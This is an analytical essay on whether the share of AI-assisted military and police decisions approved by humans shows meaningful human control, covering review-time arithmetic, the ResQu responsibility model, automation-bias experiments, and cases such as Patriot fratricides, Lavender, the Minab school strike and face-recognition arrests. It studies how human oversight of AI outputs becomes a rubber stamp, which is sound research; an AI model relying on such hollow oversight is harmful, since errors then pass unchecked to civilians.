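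They also set a standard for the decision itself. A commander must be able to distinguish combatants from non-combatants, and weigh the harm to civilians, without relying on a machine's assessment or target recognition. An officer who approved a strike because software had labelled a man as a fighter would fail this standard, but the console would still issue a valid identifier. An inspector would notice the problem only by studying the recording.

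The hash cannot prove that the original record was truthful. A state could film an operator pressing a button while software chose the target. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledged that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and Altmann wants researchers to study cheating systematically. He also wants rules for weapons that destroy themselves and their glass box when they attack. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already routinely record remote-controlled attacks, and sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle.

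### Four premises

Even perfect records would only show that people took part. To conclude from a high ratio that people have control, a supporter needs four premises:

1. Human involvement is necessary for control.
2. More involvement means more control.
3. Decisions are alike enough to add together.
4. Recorded involvement reflects real influence.

A low ratio is a cause for concern only if control requires human involvement, and a rising ratio is reassuring only if more involvement brings more control. Adding decisions together is doubtful when some are lethal and others are trivial. Whether recorded involvement shows actual influence is also open to question, since *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) warns that putting a human in the loop does not assure that person a meaningful role. The first two premises would face objections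 even if every decision were equally serious and every reviewer conscientious.

### Control before the weapon is switched on

Wood (2026) argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon without taking part in its individual attacks, even if nobody can guide or stop it after launch. They exercise this control by limiting the weapon's range and explosive power, choosing when and where to use it, and specifying what it may attack. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon follows them, and argues that the policy loop is what matters for control.

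His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to find its targets. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it out at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving but enemy tanks may still be out. Nobody approves the individual engagements, so the ratio is zero, but the commander has ruled out most of the foreseeable mistakes.

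Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that requires states to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. Wood quotes its earlier position that humans should control individual attacks, not just overall operations, and considers this requirement a disguised ban. He argues that it would also forbid existing anti-missile systems, because many must react without waiting for a person.

Speed is only one reason why human involvement at the moment of decision may be of little use. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, points out that people also struggle to supervise slow operations, such as an underwater vehicle's long surveillance voyage, because so little happens that their attention drifts. She proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Before deployment, commanders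 would watch simulations of the system, slowed down for cyber defence or sped up for an underwater voyage, and then authorise particular actions. Devitt leaves open whether such systems can be predictable enough to meet legal and ethical concerns.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing control with command. They argue that meaningful human control assumes that people micromanage machines. Their model is mission command, in which a leader explains the purpose and limits of an operation and trusts subordinates to work out the details. However, mission command depends on mutual trust and shared understanding. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether machines can meet its principles, and for several they answer "Yes and No".

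The main reply to all these proposals is that limits set in advance become less reliable as conditions change. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* accepts that designers and commanders exercise much of the control over a weapon, and that operators may have the least control. But it concedes that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform or how its surroundings will change, and that testing cannot predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts.

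Suppose a commander sends Wood's anti-tank weapon into an area that a farm vehicle enters at random, on average once every 50 hours. The chance that a farm vehicle enters during the weapon's search is about 2 percent for a one-hour search, 18 percent for a ten-hour search and 62 percent for a two-day search. If nearby fighting makes farmers flee on their tractors, and vehicles arrive ten times as often, the chance for a one-hour search rises to 18 percent. The commander's instructions and the ratio have stayed the same, but the instructions now give much less protection.

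Wood partly accepts this point. He says a greater distance or a longer time between a weapon's release and its impact will probably require more extensive precautions, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He also assumes that those who use the weapons act in good faith. That assumption is reasonable for a philosopher asking whether control is possible, but less helpful to an inspector checking whether a particular force exercised it.

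The dispute is partly about what people must control. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun, but uses it negligently. The ICRC holds that humans must control a weapon's effects, and by that standard the shooter has very little control.

A low share of individual approvals therefore does not prove that control is missing. Supporters of the ratio could keep the first premise by counting advance limits as involvement, but then every weapon would score 100 percent. They would do better to claim only that people need to be involved again whenever conditions may have changed enough to make the original limits unsafe. A ratio of zero would then be much more worrying for a two-day search near farmland than for a one-hour search of empty sea.

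### More reviews in the same number of hours

The premise that more involvement means more control is plausible if each additional review is as good as the others. This is unlikely when the same staff have to do more reviews. Suppose six people work eight hours each, giving a force 48 reviewer-hours a day, or 172,800 seconds. Its software produces 8,640 recommendations in that time. If the reviewers check a share *r* of them, the average time for each is

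t = 172,800 / (8,640 × r) = 20/r seconds

| Share reviewed | Items reviewed | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8,640 | 20 seconds |
| 50% | 4,320 | 40 seconds |
| 25% | 2,160 | 80 seconds |
| 10% | 864 | 200 seconds |

A reviewer may be able to compare two clear photographs of a face in twenty seconds, but cannot search hours of aerial video in that time for signs that a family lives in a building. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI systems that write and test software, argues that review is effective only if the reviewer has enough time. If a competent reviewer needs longer than the decision allows, the paper recommends taking the action out of the approval queue and letting the system act within preset limits.

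If reviewers check only 10 percent of the 8,640 recommendations, nobody checks the other 7,776. Suppose 100 of the recommendations are wrong, and reviewers who spend 200 seconds on each item catch 90 percent of the errors they see. A random tenth of the items will contain about ten errors, so the reviewers will catch about nine. If they instead review every item for 20 seconds and catch only 30 percent of the errors, they will catch 30. With these invented figures, the higher ratio gives more protection even though each approval is less reliable.

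The result is different if the task takes a minimum amount of time. If nobody can spot an error in less than a minute, reviewers who check everything at 20 seconds each will catch none, while those who check a tenth will still catch about nine. The result also changes if the force has a good way to choose what people review. If a screening tool puts 60 of the 100 errors into the tenth that people see, they will catch 54, but the 40 errors the tool missed will go through unchecked. Reviewers at the AI companies in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* depend on this kind of selection, since they examine only some of the cases that AI monitors flag, often after AI agents have reviewed them.

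A force can also avoid the trade-off by acting on fewer recommendations or hiring more reviewers. If it required 200 seconds of review before acting on a recommendation, the same six people could clear 864 a day, a tenth of the original number. Reviewing all 8,640 for that long would take 60 people. In both cases a human would have reviewed every recommendation the force acted on, so the ratio would be 100 percent. The ratio would also be 100 percent if six people spent 20 seconds on each of the 8,640, which is the cheapest option for a force that wants a high ratio without slowing down.

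## Involvement without influence on the outcome

Even when reviewers have enough time, their recorded involvement may not reflect real influence. One way to check is to measure how well the machine's output alone predicts the final action. If it predicts every strike, the people who approved the strikes made no difference to which ones went ahead.

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer turned this idea into a formula in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. The formula measures causal responsibility, or how far the human's own contribution, rather than the machine's output, determines what happens. They distinguish this from role responsibility, the duties an organisation gives someone. An officer may have a duty to verify every target and still have little effect on which targets the force attacks.

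### How the measure works

For a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the final choice to an operator, the model needs three variables. Y is the machine's classification, "target" or "not a target". X is the operator's choice to engage or abort. Z is whether the weapon engages. Because the operator makes the final choice, Z always matches X.

The measure also needs entropy, written H, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, since everyone knows how it will land. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time is in between, at about 0.47 bits. The formula for an event with probability *p* is

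H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

H(Z) is an outsider's uncertainty about whether the weapon will engage. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after the outsider learns the machine's classification. The human's causal responsibility is the remaining share:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

A value of 0 means that the machine's output completely determines the outcome, and 1 means that the outcome is independent of it.

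Suppose the machine labels half of all cases "target" and an operator decides every case individually.

| What the operator does | Involvement ratio | Uncertainty about Z | Uncertainty once Y is known | Resp(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |
| Reverses it at random in 10% of cases | 100% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.47 |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |

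The human-involvement ratio is the same in all three rows, so it can be 100 percent even when the human has no influence on the outcome. The 0.47 in the middle row is high because even occasional reversals leave an outsider unsure about every case. It does not mean that the operator decided 47 percent of the cases.

The result also depends on which cases the analyst includes, even though the officers' work is the same. In the earlier railway station example, the cameras scanned 100,000 faces and raised 200 alerts, and officers stopped 150 people. If the analyst includes only the alerts, Y never varies, so it doesn't help predict whom the officers stop, and Resp is 1. If the analyst includes all 100,000 faces, Resp falls to about 0.10, because the software decided nearly every case by not raising an alert.

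### Influence and good judgement

Resp measures how much the operator affects the outcome, and it counts harmful and useful effects equally. The operator who tosses a coin therefore gets the highest possible score, despite being unfit to approve strikes.

Suppose the machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, half of them false alarms and half missed targets. An operator who always follows the machine gets 900 cases right. Three other operators each reverse 100 recommendations, half of them "target" and half "not a target", so all three have a Resp of 0.47.

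| What the operator reverses | Correct outcomes | Resp(Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 0 |
| The 100 errors | 1,000 | 0.47 |
| 100 cases at random | about 820 | 0.47 |
| 100 correct recommendations | 800 | 0.47 |

Two of the three operators who influence the outcome do worse than the one who has no influence. A commander could improve the unit's score by ordering operators to reverse every tenth recommendation at random, but the unit would then kill more people by mistake.

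The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. An operator who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would have an override rate of 100 percent, but Resp would still be 0 because an outsider who knew the machine's output could predict every outcome.

The measure also does not weight decisions by how much is at stake. If an operator follows 999 of 1,000 recommendations but calls off one strike on a building full of families, Resp is only about 0.01, even though that refusal may have been the operator's most important decision all year.

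### How much influence a sensible operator would have

Douer and Meyer used the formula to estimate how much influence an operator would have when making the best use of the machine. They modelled a weapon that detects objects and classifies each as a target or "noise", which is something that looks like a target but the weapon should not attack. The operator sees the classification, has some information of their own, and decides whether to engage.

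Detection sensitivity, or *d′*, describes how well the machine and the operator can each tell targets from noise. Suppose a sensor gives each object a reading, and targets have higher readings on average. *d′* is the distance between the average for targets and the average for noise, measured in standard deviations. A sensor with a *d′* of 0 can't tell targets from noise. With a threshold halfway between the averages, a sensor with a *d′* of 1 classifies 69 percent of objects correctly, and one with a *d′* of 2.3 classifies 87 percent correctly.

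In a numerical example where one object in five is a target, the operator's causal responsibility drops below 20 percent when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times the operator's. If the machine and the operator are equally good, the operator's responsibility is 40 to 60 percent. If they are equally poor, it is 60 to 80 percent, because the operator has little reason to follow a poor machine.

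Operators can lose influence even without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. The operator in the model gives the machine's output the weight its reliability justifies, and should follow it more often as the machine improves. A force can therefore keep its ratio at 100 percent for years while its operators affect fewer and fewer outcomes.

The operator's influence falls much less when the operator and the machine's designers have different priorities. Suppose the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator. If both use similar thresholds for calling something a target, the operator's share of influence is less than 10 percent. If their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten, it rises to 40 or 50 percent. An operator who gives much more weight to civilian deaths than the designers did should therefore overrule even a far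 more accurate machine fairly often.

The modelled weapon gives the same result whether the operator is in the loop or on it. An operator who always has time to decide will make the same choice from the same information, whether the button approves an attack or stops it. But an operator who is distracted, or has only three seconds, may press nothing. The weapon then does not fire if the operator is in the loop, and attacks if the operator is on it. The model leaves out time, so this equivalence is a poor guide to air defence.

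The model assumes a rational operator who has ample time, knows the machine's error rates, and gets information from a source independent of the machine's, such as a camera when the machine relies on radar. This independence favors the human, because an operator who sees only the machine's own display has no other information to check its classification against, and would do best to follow it whenever the machine's priorities match their own.

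Conditions must also stay stable while the analyst collects data. Suppose a reviewer reverses 20 percent of recommendations in the first half of a shift but gets tired and reverses none in the second. The pooled figure is 10 percent, which gives a Resp of 0.47. The two halves give 0.72 and 0 when calculated separately. The pooled score would not show that the reviewer had no influence for half the shift.

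A short record of unbroken approvals also does not prove that Resp is zero. An operator who reverses one recommendation in ten will still follow 30 in a row about 4 percent of the time.

### Experiments with students

People do not always behave like the rational operator in the model. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with what people did and with how responsible they felt. They recruited 60 students at Tel Aviv University, most of them in engineering, to play quality-control workers in a factory. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and decided whether it represented an intact or a defective item. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified the item.

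Forty percent of the items were defective. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Half the students saw lengths that were hard to tell apart (a *d′* of 1), and half saw lengths that were easier to tell apart (2.3). Every student worked with a less accurate system (a *d′* of 1) and a more accurate one (2.3). They did 100 trials with each system, and the first 50 were practice.

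In a second experiment, 30 more students worked with the harder lengths and two accurate systems. One system was set to the same priorities as the students. The other was set to avoid missing defects even if that meant many false alarms, so it flagged 80 percent of all items as defective and was right about only half of those.

| Experiment | Student's *d′* | System's *d′* | Predicted Resp | Measured Resp |
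|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |
| 2, same priorities | 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 43% |
| 2, different priorities | 1 | 2.3 | 73% | 85% |

The predicted and measured averages had a correlation of 0.98, but this rests on only six pairs of averages, and a correlation shows only that the figures rise and fall together. For students with the harder lengths and an accurate system that shared their priorities, the measured influence was nearly four times the prediction.

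That extra influence made the decisions worse. In the first experiment, these students and the accurate system together reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3. The students would have done better if they had ignored the rectangles and copied the red and green squares. Douer and Meyer concluded that the students overestimated their own ability. An auditor who looked only at Resp would have preferred these students to ones who trusted the system more and made fewer mistakes.

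The students also rated their own contribution in a questionnaire. Across the six averages, their ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with their measured influence. But in the statistical analysis, the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. A force that asked its operators whether they felt in control might therefore learn mostly what they thought of the system.

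The task was far easier than checking a military target. Each rectangle stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, and the students learned at once whether they had been right. An officer who approves a strike may never find out who was in the building, and so has a much harder time learning how far to trust the machine. The experiments support the claim that people's influence tends to fall as the machines get better, but the percentages may not carry over to other tasks.

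### Agreeing with a machine for good reasons

A person who agrees with a reliable machine may still be in control. Suppose a police officer compares pairs of photographs and decides whether they show the same person, without looking at the software's answer. Half the pairs match, and the officer and the software are each right 95 percent of the time, independently. They will agree on about 90 percent of pairs, and Resp will be about 0.45, even though the software has no effect on the officer's decisions. If each is right 99 percent of the time, Resp falls to 0.14. Two good judges of the same photographs will usually give the same answer, and their agreement lowers Resp just as it would if one were copying the other.

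Douer and Meyer could reply that they set out to measure the human's unique contribution. If the police used the software without the second officer, about 98 percent of the results would be the same. This is a good answer to the question of how much the officer adds, but it does not show that the officer lacks control.

The argument for linking Resp to meaningful human control assumes that such control requires the human to have some causal responsibility for the outcome. There are good reasons to doubt this. A driving instructor with a good pupil may go a whole lesson without touching the second brake. An observer could predict everything the car did from the pupil's actions, so the instructor's Resp would be zero, even though the instructor was ready to stop the car throughout. Resp is calculated from what the person did, so it doesn't measure this kind of control, which depends on what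 the person would do if something went wrong.

The formula also does not count influence that stays the same from case to case. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) argues that cars and military robots do not act independently of people, because humans initiate, supervise and manage what they do. A commander who bans a weapon from a town prevents every attack there. The ban adds no variation to the cases outside the town, so it does not raise the commander's Resp. The commander in Wood's example, who kept an anti-tank weapon away from farmland, would also score zero if the weapon then picked every target by itself.

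An average over many cases can't show what someone contributed to one disaster. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) addresses this part of the problem by proposing two measures for a single past decision. One estimates how much of the relevant information came from the human rather than the machine. The other scores how reasonable the human's action was, given what the person knew at the time.

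In a worked example, a system reports a signal, such as a fault or an attack. Based on the system alone, the signal has a 72 percent chance of being real. Based only on the human's separate observation, the chance is 1 percent. Combining both sources optimally gives 8 percent. The human's share of the information is 79 percent, because the combined estimate is much closer to the human's figure than to the system's. The human rejects the alert, and the signal turns out to be real. The decision still gets the top score of 1 for reasonableness, because rejecting the alert was the better choice given the available information.

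Someone who follows a reliable machine for good reasons could likewise get a low information score and a high reasonableness score. This answers the objection that the model counts every agreement as a failure. However, the reasonableness score depends on the values an analyst assigns to the outcomes, and even on their units. In the worked example, accepting the alert scores almost 0. If the analyst divides all the payoffs by 100, as if converting cents to dollars, accepting it scores about 0.85, although the decision is the same.

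The score also can't show whether the person thought about the decision. An officer who studies the evidence behind 500 sound recommendations and approves them all can get the same score as one who approves them without looking. An inspector could tell the two apart only by seeing what each does when the machine is wrong, which means waiting for a real error or planting one.

### Blame without power

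A person with little influence over an outcome can still get most of the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an example from an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports that a full container is empty. If the operator presses the button, the milk is ruined, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Checking a container in person takes 15 minutes and costs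 750 shekels in lost production.

The alerts are right about 99.975 percent of the time, and operators estimated that they could correctly recall whether a container was full about 90 percent of the time. Even when an operator thinks an alert is false, the chance that it is false is only about 0.2 percent. In that case, following the alert costs about 11 shekels on average, while checking costs about 748. The best policy is therefore always to press the button, which makes the operator's Resp zero.

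The researchers described three incidents to five people at the factory. In one, an operator followed a false alert during a busy shift and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought following the alert was mostly the right thing to do. The shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality manager and the chief financial officer all blamed the operator in the incident for the loss. In another incident, an operator doubted an alert, went to check and found it was correct. Three of the five held that operator responsible for the resulting delay.

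Five people are too few to support a general conclusion, and the researchers call the answers anecdotal. The answers suggested that people assign more responsibility to others than to themselves, but the students in the laboratory experiments rated another person's responsibility about the same as their own.

The calculation also leaves out a valid point from the critics at the factory, that the operator could have called the shift supervisor. The supervisor had filled the container half an hour before the false alert, and a full container usually lasts about four hours, so a call would have made it almost certain that the alert was false. Checking is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13 percent, so the call would have changed the best decision. The operator's score of zero assumes that they had only their own memory to go on. Similarly, an officer who approves a bad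 strike may have had no influence given what was on the screen, but could have had some by phoning a colleague who knew the area.

Larger studies also find that people blame operators who could do little to prevent the outcome. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated how responsible a driver, her automated car and its manufacturer were for a crash. According to PAVE's summary, they put most of the blame on the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made it harder for her to avoid the crash.

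Fear of blame may also affect what an operator approves. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a drone strike that could stop a terrorist attack but might kill a child. Participants held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. A pilot who expects this reaction has a reason to approve the strike, and the approval will count as human involvement.

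People don't always single out the human for blame, though. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies in which 628 participants judged stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, human or machine, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. This suggests how a rule requiring human approval could create a crumple zone. If a military requires officers to verify every target, an officer who approves a wrong one appears to have broken the rule, even if nobody could have spotted the error in the time allowed.

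*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) proposes a way of assigning responsibility that would protect some of these people. It considers a system that decides by itself when it is confident and passes uncertain cases to a person. If an error occurs that a human working alone would have avoided, the paper assigns responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the rule for passing on cases. If the system passed on the case and a human working alone would have made the same error, it holds the human responsible.

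If a court extended this approach to a system in which people approve every case, it would not blame an officer whom the software had misled. It would first have to establish what the officer would have decided without the software, and an approval log is no evidence of that because the officer saw the recommendation every time. Any responsibility assigned to the AI would also have to pass to a person or an organisation, because software can't pay compensation or go to prison.

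## Cases and experiments in which people approved machine output

Researchers can find out what people would have decided without a machine's advice by giving the advice to some people and withholding it from others. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students watched gauges in a simple flight simulator, and half of them also had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right.

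Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. An approval log records errors of commission as human decisions but has no entry for errors of omission. Findings from students in a simulator may not apply to soldiers and police officers, because the students have little at stake and lack the training that might protect professionals from these errors.

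### Seconds to decide in air defence

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software tracks flying objects, classifies them and can launch missiles at them. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery had received no reply to its electronic request for identification. According to the inquiry that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to launch, and they chose to do so.

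The human-involvement ratio for that engagement would be 100 percent. The inquiry found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats, not on spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the fullest available picture of nearby aircraft. They had the authority to hold fire but very few ways to check the classification.

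Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had mistaken his aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready in case the threat was real. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had given an order to fire. An analyst who counted only individual approvals would record a 0 for this engagement, but one who counted the chance to intervene would record a 1, since people were watching the screens and had just changed the launchers' status.

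In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in 30 days, and the army had about 60 Patriot units in the field, so units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If software misclassifies one observation in a million, operators who always trust it will almost never be wrong, but they will still shoot down a few friendly aircraft.

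In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts looked for a wider pattern across the Patriot incidents and the downing of three airliners between 1988 and 2020. Bode writes in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025) that automation leaves operators with little to do for long stretches, then requires them to act very quickly, often with only a couple of seconds to decide. The systems are also too complex for operators to follow easily. Bode argues that militaries have come to accept this reduced role as normal through decades of use. Bode and Watts chose cases in which something went wrong, so their 2021 study can explain how review fails but not how often.

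In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. Because the captain gave the order to fire, the proportion of human-involved decisions would be 100 percent, even though crew members under pressure had misread the system's correct data.

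### A person for every target in Gaza and Ukraine

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) summarises the most serious claims. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male. The system reportedly made errors in about 10 percent of cases, sometimes marking people who had only a loose connection to militant groups or none.

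The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently and check that it was lawful. The 20-second and 10 percent figures are therefore allegations, and no published log confirms or refutes them.

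In both accounts a person authorises each target, which implies that 100 percent of the decisions involve a human. The accounts differ on what that person did.

If officers checked only each target's sex, as alleged, extra time alone would not have helped much. Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and five of those 100 were women. A perfect check of each target's sex would catch those five errors. Officers would still approve the other 95 wrongly marked people, however long they spent on each check, unless they also checked something else.

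Amoroso and colleagues distinguish a shortage of time that comes with the task from one that commanders create. A Patriot crew facing a missile can't get more time. In Gaza, according to an unnamed source, targeting staff felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Automation had reportedly raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. A commander who sets such a pace can also slow it, so the speed of the software doesn't justify a short review.

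Even a large volume of machine output can be reviewed carefully if there are enough reviewers. In Ukraine, an AI platform called Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera footage, while people validate the targets and allocate munitions, according to *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. Spending two minutes on each asset would take 400 hours a week, which ten analysts could manage. Spending twenty minutes would take a hundred analysts. *Human vs. Machine* recommends treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning. Such a rate is a reasonable trigger for an audit, but accurate software would also produce one, and the article gives no approval rate for Avengers.

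Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, by contrast, destroys incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass drone attack could cause more deaths than it prevented. If Ukraine reported a single proportion of human-involved decisions for both systems, a night of heavy Russian drone attacks would lower it, even if nobody had reduced the oversight of offensive targeting.

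### The school in Minab

The best-documented case from 2026 is the American missile strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February, the first day of the war. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. The Pentagon began an inquiry in March but had not released its report by mid-October, when an official said it was still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what is publicly known about the inquiry's findings comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

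The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By the time of the attack it had its own walls, separate entrances and a playground, all visible from above. An analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Kaine (2026), a US senator, complained to the defence secretary that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target. If he is right, people approved the same error several times over the years.

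Central Command used the Maven Smart System to prepare its attacks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an army corps had earlier used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had required 2,000 in 2003. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped staff do much of the work on target lists in minutes rather than hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

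Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software to be at fault. If both statements are accurate, the staff took the absence of a warning as reassurance, though Palantir did not hold Maven responsible for giving one. This resembles the error of omission in the flight simulator.

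Senior commanders bypassed database notices that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date, according to people who spoke to CNN. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency". The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the presence of civilians and suggest safer ways to strike. No member of those teams reviewed the Minab site before the attack, according to Zee News.

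Accounts differ on the AI's part in the Minab school strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and others who blamed the analysts who had built the target list. He argued that AI comparing old and new satellite images might have caught the mistake. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, thought it increasingly certain that the language model Claude, working within Maven, had identified the school as a target. Later reporting has not established this. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. If that recommendation came from an old target list, it would fit Albergotti's account of where the error began.

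No approval record for the strike is public. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final decision, but his belief is weak evidence. If he is right, the strike counts as a human-involved decision in the ratio, just as a correct strike on a missile launcher would. According to Albergotti, reviewers would normally also have checked the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike and could have asked for a computer comparison of the images, but he could not establish whether anyone did.

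### Face recognition on the street

Police cases can be examined more closely because officers can check the identity of the person they stop. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the London Metropolitan Police's trials of live face recognition between June 2018 and February 2019. Officers decided which of the software's alerts were credible enough to act on.

| Stage | Number |
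|---|---|
| Alerts that Fussey and Murray could analyse | 42 |
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers judged the match credible | 26 |
| Person lost in the crowd | 4 |
| Person stopped | 22 |
| Identity check confirmed the match | 8 |
| Identity check showed the match was wrong | 14 |

Officers reviewed every alert, so the proportion of human-involved decisions would be 100 percent. They used their own judgment and rejected 38 percent of the alerts, but 14 of the 22 people they stopped were the wrong people.

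Officers caught at most 53 percent of the false alerts whose outcome is known. That figure, 16 of 30, assumes that all 16 alerts they rejected were false, but nobody checked the identities of those 16 people, and some may have been on the watchlist. The Metropolitan Police preferred to divide false alerts by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 0.1 percent. That rate describes the risk to a passer-by but is a poor measure of how well officers judged the alerts.

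The force's recent results are much better. From September 2024 to September 2025, it scanned more than 3 million faces and made 962 arrests, according to its annual report. There were roughly 2,000 alerts, of which 10, or about one in 200, were false. The proportion of human-involved decisions was 100 percent in both periods, so it would not have shown the improvement. Most of the improvement presumably came from better software and settings, because officers had fewer false alerts to catch.

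Rare errors create a different problem for reviewers. An officer who has seen 199 correct alerts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and little practice in rejecting alerts. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after a false match. By his account, he offered identity documents, which were evidence from outside the system, but the officers gave more weight to the alert and kept demanding his fingerprints.

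### Wrongful arrests in the United States

American police more often search for a face after a crime, using a still from a security camera. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A state police search had linked a poor image of the thief to Williams's driving-licence photograph. A security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft, then picked Williams out of a set of six photographs. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

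An examiner looked at the search results, a detective assembled the photographs, the contractor chose one and an official approved the warrant, but their judgements were not independent. Face-recognition software searches a very large collection for the faces most like the one in the image. If the thief's photograph isn't there, the top result may be an innocent person who closely resembles the thief, and a witness who sees that person's photograph next to five others is likely to choose it. The identification then appears to confirm the match, although both rest on the same resemblance.

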